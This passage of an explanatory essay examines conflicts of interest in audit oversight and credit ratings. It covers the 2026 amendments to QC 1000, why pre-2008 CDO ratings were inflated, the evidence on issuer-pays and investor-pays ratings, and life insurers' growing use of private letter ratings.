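The Andersen case supports both of them. As Logothetis says, the failure was the firm's. But Andersen had a good system on paper, with specialists outside the Enron team and an annual meeting of senior partners about risky clients, and Deloitte passed it. An inspector would have had to open the Enron file to learn that the audit team was overruling the specialists. Letting a firm's own risk assessments guide inspectors also gives the firm more control over the evidence, and a partner who is hiding a problem is unlikely to rate the client as risky. Logothetis says firms should not be able to predict where inspectors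 will look, so it matters a good deal how many files inspectors still choose themselves.

### What became of the outside evaluator

The plan relies on QC 1000, a quality control standard for audit firms that the board adopted in May 2024. It requires a firm to identify what could go wrong with its audits, design safeguards, and evaluate every year whether they work. The SEC approved it that September by three votes to two. Peirce (2024), one of the dissenting commissioners, agreed that the old standards needed reform but thought the board had rushed the new one.

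The original version of QC 1000 required any firm that audits more than 100 listed companies to appoint at least one outsider, with no ties that could affect their judgement, to evaluate the firm's main judgements about its own quality control. In September 2026 the PCAOB voted unanimously to drop the requirement, and the SEC approved the change on November 2, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

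Other requirements became lighter too, according to the PCAOB's announcement (2026). A firm that finds a fault in one audit now has to look for the same fault in its other audits only if that fault could have left the auditor's conclusion wrong or without enough evidence to support it. The firm can also discard its quality-control records after five years instead of seven.

Audit firms had complained that the outside evaluator would cost too much and that qualified people were hard to find, partly because candidates feared being sued. Some firms already had independent advisers. A requirement that begins at 100 clients might also discourage a mid-sized firm from taking on its 101st, which would be unfortunate because large companies already have few auditors to choose from.

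Logothetis also argued that the evaluator might not challenge the firm, because the firm would choose and pay the evaluator and could remove them, according to Soyoung Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (2026). Critics of issuer-pays ratings raise a similar concern. Logothetis said a real safeguard would require someone else to hold those powers, but that this would be difficult to arrange for private firms.

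This justifies expecting less from the evaluator, but it is a weak reason to go without one. Company audits have the same defect, and investors still prefer them to unaudited accounts. The board's investor advisers wanted to keep the requirement, arguing that outside challenge matters more now that private equity funds are buying into audit firms.

The cost argument is also weak for the largest firms. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) cites about $328,000 a year, the typical pay of an outside director at a large company, as a rough benchmark. The investor advisers thought that was far too high for such a narrow job. For a firm with 500 listed clients, it comes to $656 per client. The board considered keeping the requirement only for firms with more than 500 such clients. This would have covered five firms, whose clients make up about 98% of the American stock market by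 value. Botic voted for the whole package but said he was disappointed that the board had not taken this option.

No study can yet show how these changes affect audits. The amended standard takes effect on December 15, 2026, and the board is still planning the new inspections, which an advisory council will help design. If the board introduces them at some firms before others, researchers will be able to compare the two groups, much as Gipper, Leuz and Maffett did for the original introduction of inspections.

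## Why were structured-finance ratings so wrong before 2008?

Very few companies are safe enough to earn an AAA rating. Between 1997 and 2007, only 11.6% of rated corporate debt by value had one. Over the same period, 84% of the rated debt from a sample of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) was AAA. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank cuts into slices and sells as new securities. By the end of July 2009, only 37% of those AAA ratings had survived, as Griffin and Tang found in a 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*

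Corporate ratings held up much better in bad times than structured-finance ratings did. In the recession of the early 2000s, Moody's downgraded more than 30% of corporate bonds, but by only 1.8 notches on average. Its average downgrade of a structured security in the first nine months of 2008 was 5.8 notches, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009). Issuers paid for both kinds of rating, so the fee alone can't explain the difference.

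### How weak loans became AAA securities

Suppose a bank pools 100 equal loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. For simplicity, assume a loan that defaults pays nothing. The bank divides the rights into tranches, which take losses in a set order. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when more than 15 loans default.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000, so the senior tranche is extremely safe even though the individual loans are not.

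Now suppose that each loan has a 3% chance of defaulting in nine years out of ten, and a 23% chance in the tenth, when house prices fall everywhere. The average is still 5%, but more than 15 loans now default nearly 10% of the time, because the bad year almost always produces that many defaults. A rating agency that knew the quality of every loan but assumed that loans default independently would underestimate the senior tranche's chance of loss by a factor of more than 2,000.

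The same assumption determines how much of the pool can be rated AAA. Suppose an agency gives AAA to any tranche with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of loss.

| | Independent defaults | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that more than 15 loans default | about 1 in 27,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| Share of the pool that can be AAA | 87% | 67% |

Many CDOs repeated the process with the middle tranches of mortgage pools, which were hard to sell. A CDO might buy 100 middle tranches, each from a pool like this one and each losing money once more than 10 loans in its pool default. If all defaults are independent, about one of the 100 tranches fails, so the CDO looks very safe. In the bad year practically all of them fail together, so pooling them gives no protection.

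The real CDOs had little protection against such a year. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 of them, issued between 2005 and 2007, whose assets were themselves structured securities. On average, about 70% of the assets depended directly on home loans, and another 19% were slices of other CDOs, mostly tied to housing too. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) report in *Lemons and CDOs* that, in an overlapping sample, only about 30% of the securities that went into the CDOs were rated AAA, but over 80% of what the CDOs issued was. Bond insurance accounted for some of the difference.

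### What made the conflict worse than in corporate bonds

An agency could risk offending one corporate client among thousands, but a handful of investment banks arranged most structured deals, and each regularly returned with new ones. Structured finance also made up 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007, according to press reporting cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

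The fees were also large. S&P's 2007 list price for rating a typical CDO was about $500,000. That is about seven basis points on a deal of roughly $700 million, compared with the two or three that companies typically paid in the late 1990s.

A bank can redesign a CDO in an afternoon to get a better rating, while a company can't easily rebuild its business to gain half a notch. The agencies gave banks their rating software for free, so a bank usually knew the likely rating before it asked for one. In the central test, the agency's model estimated how much of the pool could be lost in a disaster that an AAA tranche should survive, say 30%. The bank then simulated the deal's cash flows to find the largest loss the tranche could actually survive. If that was 30.72%, the tranche passed. If it was 29%, the bank could shrink the tranche or change the pool and try again.

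Many CDO prospectuses made the sale conditional on particular grades from particular agencies, so an agency that held out for a lower grade held up the deal. The agency also typically received its full fee only if it issued the rating, though the SEC noted in 2008 that agencies sometimes got a breakup fee for the work they had done, as Efing and Hau (2015) recount in *Structured Debt Ratings*.

### What the agency added to its own model

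These incentives could have existed without affecting any ratings. To find out whether they had an effect, Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's own data on the 916 CDOs, including how much of each could be rated AAA under the agency's model. Their later work identifies the agency as S&P.

The rating agency's model allowed 63.4% of the average CDO to be rated AAA, but the banks sold 75.5% as AAA. The difference of 12.1 percentage points came from adjustments made outside the model, 84% of which made the AAA tranche larger. The average adjustment grew every year from 2005 and reached 18.2 points in 2007.

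The agency made its largest adjustments where the model gave the smallest AAA share. For the fifth of CDOs with the lowest scores, the model gave an AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. For the fifth with the highest scores, it added almost nothing. The AAA share was therefore roughly 70% to 85%, however weak the pool was.

The analysts' adjustments do not seem to have been corrections of the model's mistakes. The agencies said that their committees also considered the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, which a formal model could miss, but Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also later suffered worse downgrades, even among deals of the same type and year. Analysts correcting a crude model would tend to raise its lowest scores most, but if they had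 been doing that, the adjusted deals should have done no worse than the others.

Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. The agency then began applying its published AAA standard to new deals but kept the old one for deals it had already rated. Its use of the looser standard looks more like an error that somebody noticed than a favour to a client, and it added only about 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche. With both problems removed, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, according to the published version of the paper (2012).

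### Did banks shop for honest ratings, or did agencies give way?

The adjustments don't show whom the agency was trying to please. If the main problem was issuers shopping for ratings among honest agencies, deals with two AAA ratings should have performed better than deals with one, because two agencies had reached that rating independently.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested this on 2,790 CDOs. Investors evidently trusted a second rating, because they accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on CDOs that both Moody's and S&P had rated. On an average deal this was worth about $1.5 million to the seller, three times the fee for the extra rating. But the CDOs with both ratings had roughly three times the odds of an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment, as those rated by only one of the two agencies.

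That is evidence against shopping as the full explanation, but it is weak evidence of catering, because only 11% of the CDOs had a single rating and banks may have sought a second one for the deals that were hardest to sell.

Griffin and colleagues therefore examined the two agencies' models for 716 CDOs that both had rated. On average, the agencies' estimates of default risk for the same deal differed by 30%, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. Under a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other almost always did too.

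Moody's and S&P agreed on how much of a deal to rate AAA because the stricter agency moved towards its rival. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically added about 7% to its own result. Moody's also moved towards S&P when S&P took a more generous view of the assets, but only about half as far. Some of this is arithmetic, since agencies whose models differ must make different adjustments to reach the same AAA tranche. They might also have learned something useful from each other. But larger adjustments predicted worse downgrades, and each agency later downgraded most severely the deals whose assets it had originally considered riskier than its rival did. The agencies seem to have returned to their original opinions once there was little business left to win.

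Benmelech and Dlugosz found more support for ratings shopping in a study of 30,499 structured securities, most of which CDOs had bought as assets. After adjusting for the kind of security and its year of issue, they found that securities with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Securities that only S&P had rated did worst. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, but they compare different kinds of security from different years. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three.

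Benmelech and Dlugosz looked mostly at the securities that went into CDOs and stopped before the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until 2010. Banks may well have shopped around for ratings on mortgage bonds, while agencies gave in to them on CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves doubted that shopping had caused the collapse, because more than 80% of the securities in their sample had two or three ratings. The two practices are hard to separate completely, because an agency has reason to give in only if the client can go elsewhere.

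### Better grades for better customers

If agencies were protecting their income, their largest clients should have received the most generous ratings. Efing and Hau tested this with 1,404 pairings of a deal and an agency between 1999 and 2011. They converted each deal's grades into the interest rate those grades usually implied, and measured how much business the issuer gave that agency in the six months before and after the deal.

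Issuers divided their business unevenly among rating agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. This let Efing and Hau compare how different agencies treated the same issuer. They found that an agency that received more of an issuer's business gave that issuer's deals better ratings. One standard deviation more business lowered the interest rate implied by the ratings by 41%, although that was only about 0.04 percentage points on an average deal. The effect was larger for complicated deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

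Comparing agencies in this way avoids mistaking a well-run issuer for a favoured one. But issuers could instead have given more work to whichever agency's honest methods suited their deals, which would be ratings shopping rather than favouritism by the agency. The sample included 620 European deals and only 52 from North America, so it is better evidence about how agencies treated clients than about American subprime mortgages.

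Dun & Bradstreet spun off Moody's in October 2000, which gave Moody's managers a share price of their own to worry about. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw Hill, so it serves as a benchmark. In *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same new corporate bonds. Moody's was on average 0.30 notches stricter than S&P from 1995 to 1999 and 0.29 notches more lenient from 2001 to 2005. The study found no change in S&P's own standards.

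Moody's ratings also became less accurate relative to S&P's, judged by both actual defaults and a standard model of default risk, so Moody's had not simply learned that these borrowers were safer than it had thought. The shift was larger for companies that also issued a lot of structured securities, and a smaller test on CDOs gave a similar result. Fitch was expanding at the time, which might have pushed Moody's to compete harder, but Kedia and colleagues also found the shift in industries where competition from Fitch had changed least. With only one company and one flotation to study, it is hard to rule out other changes at Moody's after 2000 as the cause. But the fee model stayed the same throughout, which suggests that managers' incentives matter as well as who pays the firm.

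### What insiders told the inquiries

Former Moody's managers described the same pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team rating American CDOs of structured securities, said he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency. Richard Michalek, another former Moody's executive, testified that the threat of losing business, even if not realized, had "absolutely tilted the balance" away from independence.

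By 2008 the SEC had reviewed more than two million emails. One analyst had written that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang also accepted, in a draft of their paper, that the emails contained little more than a few embarrassments.

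S&P later settled with federal and state justice departments for $1.375 billion and Moody's for $864 million, and each firm agreed to a statement of facts. According to *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), S&P's statement describes a tougher CDO model that the firm did not release on schedule because it was worried about losing business. At Moody's, an analyst working on a new method warned that "the correlations will be a big problem" because they would make AAA ratings harder to achieve. Griffin advised the Justice Department on both cases, so he is not neutral, but both firms agreed to the statements he quotes.

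### The case for bad models and bad data

The agencies admitted that they had set correlations too low, but said they had taken their assumptions from historical data. This explanation is plausible because, in the example with one bad year in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten years of records contain no bad year. An honest analyst using such records would conclude that defaults were nearly independent.

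According to Griffin, both agencies assumed a default correlation of only 0.01 to 0.02 between the mortgage securities inside CDOs. The bad year in the example produces a correlation of about 0.08. If we lower the correlation to 0.01 and keep one bad year in ten, the senior tranche loses money about 1% of the time instead of nearly 10%.

Much of the data was also false, so even a fully independent agency that trusted it would have been wrong. Griffin cites his own work with Gonzalo Maturana, which found that 48.8% of the loans in privately issued mortgage securities had an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second mortgage or a false claim that the owner lived in the house.

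Banks also put the worst securities into CDOs. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that securities in CDOs were downgraded at least twice as severely as other securities with the same initial rating. After they allowed for yield and other visible signs of risk, the securities in CDOs still did 50% to 90% worse. An agency that treated every BBB security as typical of that rating would have underestimated the risk of nearly every CDO.

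Griffin and Tang's results suggest how much of the failure came from the models themselves. Without the agency's adjustments and the misapplied AA standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. But BBB would also have been far too high. Historically, about 1% of BBB companies defaulted over three years. By July 2009, the agencies had cut 35% of the AAA ratings in the sample to CC or D, which meant that default was close or had already happened. Errors in the models' assumptions and data must account for most of the remaining gap.

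The remaining gap could still reflect a conflict of interest, because somebody had to choose the assumptions. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) came closest to separating that conflict from error. It compared two teams at the same agency that used the same model on the same 355 CDOs. One team rated new deals and dealt with the banks, while the other monitored the deals afterwards.

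On average, the monitoring team's correlation estimates were about 15% higher than the rating team's, and it rated the underlying assets a third of a notch lower. Deals were more likely to be severely downgraded later if the monitoring team had assumed a higher correlation than the rating team, which suggests that its estimates were more accurate. The monitoring team made its estimates a few months later, when the pools were more complete, but the gap was just as clear for pools that had been nearly full from the start, and it existed before the mortgage market turned in 2007. Both teams had access to the same historical data, so a lack of data can't easily explain why they disagreed.

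According to the monitoring team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test. The agency did not downgrade these tranches before the monitoring team's first report. So at least some bad ratings stayed in place even though people inside the firm had better numbers.

However, the difference between the teams was modest. The monitoring team's estimate of AAA-grade losses was only about 5% higher, far too little to turn a sound security into a worthless one. The evidence that a conflict of interest existed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused most of the losses. The conflict clearly made ratings more lenient and less accurate, but an agency without one would probably still have missed much of the danger.

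### Two years with no new fees to win

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflated ratings to win business, but argues that removing the incentive would not have made S&P's ratings accurate. His evidence comes from July 2007 to June 2009, when the market for new subprime securities had collapsed. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and practically none after that. S&P had no new subprime fees to win, and its reputation would have benefited from getting the old ratings right.

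S&P still kept its ratings too high. In April 2008, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of market indexes would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade (BBB- or better), including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds from a slightly larger group that it expected to lose everything. All 257 did, including 39 that S&P had rated investment grade at the time.

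The problem was also visible in market prices, so S&P could have seen it without access to UBS's research. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge credit risk. He partly blames the issuer-pays model, because an agency that can earn money without doing its job well has little reason to maintain its skills.

Lucas was a CDO analyst at UBS when it made these forecasts, so he is comparing S&P with his own employer. He also chose forecasts that proved right, and anyone else would look slow by comparison. Although UBS saw the danger, its subprime losses eventually reached about $45 billion.

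A bigger difficulty is that S&P was reviewing ratings it had issued when issuers were still paying it fees. If an agency starts with an inflated AAA and revises it slowly, the rating will stay inflated for some time, whatever the agency's current incentives. A fair test of ratings without the conflict would need new ratings by analysts with no earlier grade to defend, and there were almost no new subprime securities to rate.

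S&P had other reasons to hold back on downgrades. Downgrading a security means admitting an earlier mistake, which might lead to a lawsuit, and many investors don't want their holdings downgraded, as Lucas himself points out. The banks could have taken other business away from an agency that downgraded too fast. Lucas thinks this unlikely because the banks needed S&P's ratings for other business and had given up on subprime, and their own analysts were publishing gloomier forecasts than S&P's. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of losing business, but it doesn't address S&P's reluctance to admit error.

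S&P's monitoring team produced better estimates of credit risk than the team rating new deals, which also makes it harder to believe that nobody at S&P could judge that risk. S&P didn't act on those estimates. Fitch had no new subprime fees to win either, but by Lucas's account it downgraded subprime securities the most in 2007 and 2008, although its ratings were still too high. The lack of fees therefore didn't make every agency equally slow, so S&P's slowness must have had causes specific to S&P.

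In this episode, cutting off new fees did not correct old ratings within two years. If Lucas is right about the lost skills, changing who pays would take even longer to improve new ratings, because the agency would first have to hire and keep analysts who could do the work.

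## Do ratings become more accurate when investors pay or the law is tightened?

S&P lost its subprime fees in 2007, but issuers still paid for its other ratings. The payer did change in July 1974, when S&P began charging companies for bond ratings, four years after Moody's had done so. The two agencies rated many of the same bonds, so Moody's ratings can serve as a benchmark for S&P's.

Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's grades on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher grades than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its grades rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy would have raised both agencies' grades, so it can't explain why S&P caught up. S&P's grades also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

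They estimate that the higher ratings cut the interest on a typical bond by about 0.10 percentage points, or $51,000 a year. At the fees agencies charged in the late 1990s, that saving would have covered the fee within four months.

Samuel Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* covers the same period and reaches a conclusion more favorable to issuer-pays. When an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company than an investor-paid one, the company tended to be more profitable later. Agencies that had switched to charging issuers also became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to those that had not. Bonsall's explanation is that companies share information with an agency they hire that they would not share with an outsider.

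Both findings can be true. Suppose 200 companies publish identical figures, but half of them have a 1% chance of default and half have a 7% chance. An agency that sees only the published figures puts them all at 4% and rates them all BB. Then the companies start paying the agency and show it their unpublished figures. The agency raises the 100 sound companies to BBB but leaves the 100 shaky ones at BB because it doesn't want to upset them. The average grade has gone up by half a category, and the grades now predict default better. They would be more accurate still if the agency had the same information but no clients to please, because it would then have downgraded the shaky companies.

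Grades rose most where issuers had most to gain, which suggests that some of the increase was leniency. But companies that paid higher fees may also have had more information to show the agency, and so few American companies defaulted in the 1970s that counting defaults at each grade would not show how much of the increase was leniency. If Bonsall is right about the cause, ratings became more accurate because agencies had better evidence, which they could in principle get without taking the issuer's money.

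### Agencies that subscribers pay

The more recent comparisons mostly use Egan-Jones, a small agency that was still funded entirely by subscriptions in 2013. In *The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation* (2012), Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared its ratings with S&P's for the same companies. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when a company had a lot of short-term debt, had a new chief executive or finance chief, or had given S&P a small share of its past bonds to rate. Such companies will soon need more ratings, might switch agencies, or have business that S&P could still win. Even if Egan-Jones was too harsh, that alone would not explain why the gap widened where S&P had more to gain.

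In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (2013), Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia compared Moody's, which is paid by issuers, with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by subscribers. Rapid Ratings warned of defaults earlier, but it also changed its grades more often. It relies on a statistical model of companies' accounts, while Moody's relies on analysts and committees, so the difference could come from the method rather than from who pays.

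Xia (2014) then asked whether an investor-paid agency affects its rivals, in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* After Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company followed its credit risk more closely, and changes in those ratings gave investors more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked those that were about to get more attention anyway. If the effect is real, investors can benefit from an investor-paid rating even when issuer-paid ratings remain.

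### Investors who want a high grade

All this assumes that investors want accurate ratings, but insurance companies also have a reason to want high ones, because the rules require them to hold more capital against bonds with lower grades. Capital is money from the owners that can absorb losses, and the owners would rather use it for something else.

In the mid-2010s, one additional generous rating could sharply reduce the capital an insurer needed. An insurer holding $100 million of bonds needed about $1.3 million of capital if they were rated BBB and $4.6 million if they were rated BB. When two agencies disagreed about a bond, the lower grade counted, but with three or more grades, the second-lowest counted. So if Moody's rated a bond BB+ and S&P rated it BBB-, the insurer had to treat it as BB+. If Egan-Jones then rated it BBB, the second-lowest grade became S&P's BBB-, and the capital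 requirement fell by more than two-thirds.

Investors who face capital rules prefer bonds that pay a high yield for their grade. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) looked for signs that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, responded to this demand. Among American corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015, Egan-Jones gave better grades to those with higher yields, after controlling for many features of the bond and its issuer. The pattern was stronger near the line between investment and speculative grade, where a better grade saves the most capital. Moody's, which issuers pay, showed no such pattern.

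A high yield is an odd reason for a better grade, because it usually means that other investors think the bond is risky. But an agency that was good at spotting underpriced bonds would produce the same pattern, and only data on later defaults could show which explanation is right. Fazeli also cites earlier work by Valentina Bruno and the two Cornaggias, who found that Egan-Jones reacted faster than Moody's to changes in the economy, and that its ratings did not get materially worse after the SEC allowed their use in regulation in December 2007.

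Subscribers can also want a *low* grade, because an investor with a short position gains if a bond's price falls. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely telling the regulator that it did not know its subscribers' positions. Egan-Jones staff knew some of them, and the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, at least three times.

In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested whether knowing a client's position affects ratings. They adapted an experiment by Jollineau, Tanlu and Winn (2014), in which business students play rating analysts and receive the output of a rating model. Each student rated two companies, one safer and one riskier. Students who learned that an important client had a long position gave higher ratings than those whose client had a short position. The bias was smaller when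 the students believed that the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students are not professional analysts, and we can't tell from the experiment how large the effect is at a real agency, but the results suggest that changing who pays may only change the direction of the bias.

### Private letters for life insurers

The American life insurance industry is the largest current test of what investors want. Life insurers hold bonds for decades to pay future claims, and they increasingly rely on private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, gives a private rating the same weight as a public one.

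In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six risk categories with twenty. Under the old categories, an A- bond needed no more capital than an AAA bond but paid more interest, so insurers had an incentive to buy the riskiest bonds in each category. The new charges removed that incentive but created a different one.

| Grade | Capital for $100 million of bonds before 2021 | Capital since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
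| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Before 2021, raising a bond's rating from BB- to BB+ saved the insurer nothing, but it now saves almost $2.9 million for every $100 million of bonds. A rule that follows risk more closely also creates more cases in which a slightly better rating saves insurers money.

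Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, rising from 1.5% to about 12% of their bonds. Most of the ratings come from Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. According to IMF figures reported by Institutional Investor, the number of private securities rated by specialized firms rose from about 2,000 in 2019 to 7,000 in 2023, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in both years.

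*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each insurer's capital charge would rise if the 2021 rules applied to the bonds it already held. Insurers facing larger increases bought more privately rated bonds. One standard deviation more exposure to the rules raised the share of these bonds in an insurer's portfolio by 0.77 percentage points, about half of the average share before the reform. The effect was strongest at insurers that were short of capital. Insurers say that they use private ratings to keep sensitive business information private, but that alone would not explain why their use of them depended on how much the rules cost them.

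Drexler and Polacek (2026) also found this link, but with different timing. In *Market Knows Best*, a Chicago Fed paper, they report that large insurers responded as early as 2018, after the NAIC had announced its plans, and that the effect faded out by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues found that it began around 2021 and kept growing. Both teams agree that saving capital was a motive, but their papers give different impressions of whether it still is.

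### How flattering are the private grades?

Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School published the best-known estimate in May 2026, in *Rating Without Market Discipline*. They used insurers' annual filings, which cover more than $4 trillion of assets, to compare privately and publicly rated bonds in the same regulatory category. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to become impaired, meaning that the insurer no longer expected to get all its money back, although the rate was still below 1%. Agencies also downgraded them less often. The difference in risk equalled two to three notches, so a private BBB carried about the same risk as a public BB+ or BB.

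Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter, to reduce the chance that unmeasured differences between the bonds explained the results. They also adjusted for terms such as collateral, which can justify different grades for two bonds from one company. The privately rated bond had a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated one. When a bond moved from a public to a private rating, its charge also fell. They estimate that about half of the apparent fall in portfolio risk after the 2021 reform disappears once they correct for inflated private grades.

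Drexler and Polacek tested ratings against market prices and defaults. Between 2020 and 2025, insurers that bought a privately rated bond got a yield 1.26 percentage points higher than on a similar bond with the same public rating. Among publicly rated bonds, that is about the difference in yield between A- and BBB-, which are three notches apart. But buyers also demand a higher yield on bonds that are hard to sell, and an agency that rates only the chance of default is not wrong to ignore this.

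The authors therefore measured default risk and illiquidity separately. After adjusting for the bonds' features, they found that privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, which they equate to one rating notch. Publicly rated bonds one notch apart differ in yield by about 0.57 points around that level. In insurers' sales, they found that selling a whole issue costs about 0.47 points more in yield if its rating is private. Default risk and illiquidity together explain most of the 1.26-point yield gap, in roughly equal parts. Treating the whole gap as rating inflation would overstate the inflation by a factor of about two.

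The default gap was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches, for the safer half of the bonds by grade, and there was no gap for the riskier half. These figures are based on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. A bond counts as defaulted only when an insurer reports it in the lowest regulatory category, which often follows from its rating. If private agencies are slow to downgrade, as the Columbia team found, the count may miss some failing bonds.

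When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield instead of the same grade, the private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. The buyers evidently knew the real risk, since the yield reflected it, but their capital charge was based on the grade. They were in the same position as the bond manager under the 1936 bank rule, except that they may have helped to arrange the grade. Regulators, and through them policyholders, rely on the grade without knowing the real risk.

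The NAIC had the most direct evidence, because its staff rate some securities themselves. In a report, it compared the staff's ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings they later received, and the private ratings were on average three notches higher. After industry complaints, it withdrew the report in 2025 for "further editorial work" and has not published a new version.

The 109 securities are not a fair sample, since an insurer has little reason to seek a private rating unless it expects a better grade. Suppose the staff and the agency are both unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one notch, and that insurers switch only when the private grade is higher. The average gap would then be 1.13 notches. A three-notch gap would require each side's errors to have a standard deviation of about 2.7 notches, and neither grade would then be much use. So selection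 probably explains only part of the gap.

### KBRA's reply

Three executives at KBRA, which sells private ratings and so has an interest in the argument, answered the Columbia paper within weeks (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026). They object that an impairment is an accounting judgement, not a default, and that the paper counts a one-dollar impairment the same as a multimillion-dollar one. They add that its strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, about a tenth of the privately rated total, yet it applies a two-notch correction to all privately rated bonds. The paper's data also don't identify which agency gave each rating.

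The objection about impairments is weaker now that the Chicago paper has found a gap in defaults too. The objection to extending the result to every bond is stronger. Both papers find inflated ratings, but the Columbia gap is clearest among speculative bonds, while Drexler and Polacek found theirs among safer ones. Estimates of how many notches too high a particular bond is rated therefore deserve little confidence.

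Cox and colleagues are also right that an average can hide differences between agencies. The Royal Gazette reports that Morningstar makes the same point, and that both firms say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. The agencies are well placed to prove this because they know which private ratings they gave and how the bonds performed. Gschossmann and colleagues cite separate work by Bonsall and others (2024) that found Egan-Jones's ratings more optimistically biased, so the agencies may differ.

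KBRA's last argument is about the size of the problem. The Columbia authors estimate that correct grades would require insurers to hold $4 billion to $4.5 billion more capital, about 0.5% of what the industry has, and would lower its main capital ratio from 868% to 830%. This is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but less so for insurers that rely heavily on private ratings. Privately rated assets make up 36% of the portfolio at Everlake, which Blackstone owns, and 24% at Apollo's Athene, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* The losses so far also come from fairly calm years, and mortgage ratings looked accurate in calm years too.

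### Who chooses and pays for a private letter?

Drexler and Polacek describe private letters as ratings that investors pay for, and treat them as evidence that investor-pays ratings can be inflated. KBRA's disclosure suggests something closer to issuer-pays. KBRA lists "issuers, insurers, guarantors and/or underwriters of debt securities" as the parties that pay it for assigning ratings, and says that subscribers pay for its website. The "insurers" in that list may well be firms that guarantee bonds, not life insurers that buy them. The filings that researchers use don't name the agency, so they can't show who paid for a given letter. The private letter market is therefore weaker evidence about investor-pays ratings than Drexler and Polacek imply.

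Who pays for the rating may matter little here, because the borrower and the insurer buying the bond both want a high grade, which lowers the borrower's interest costs and the insurer's capital charge. A large insurer that doesn't pay the agency can presumably still influence which one is chosen, by refusing to buy bonds without a suitable grade.

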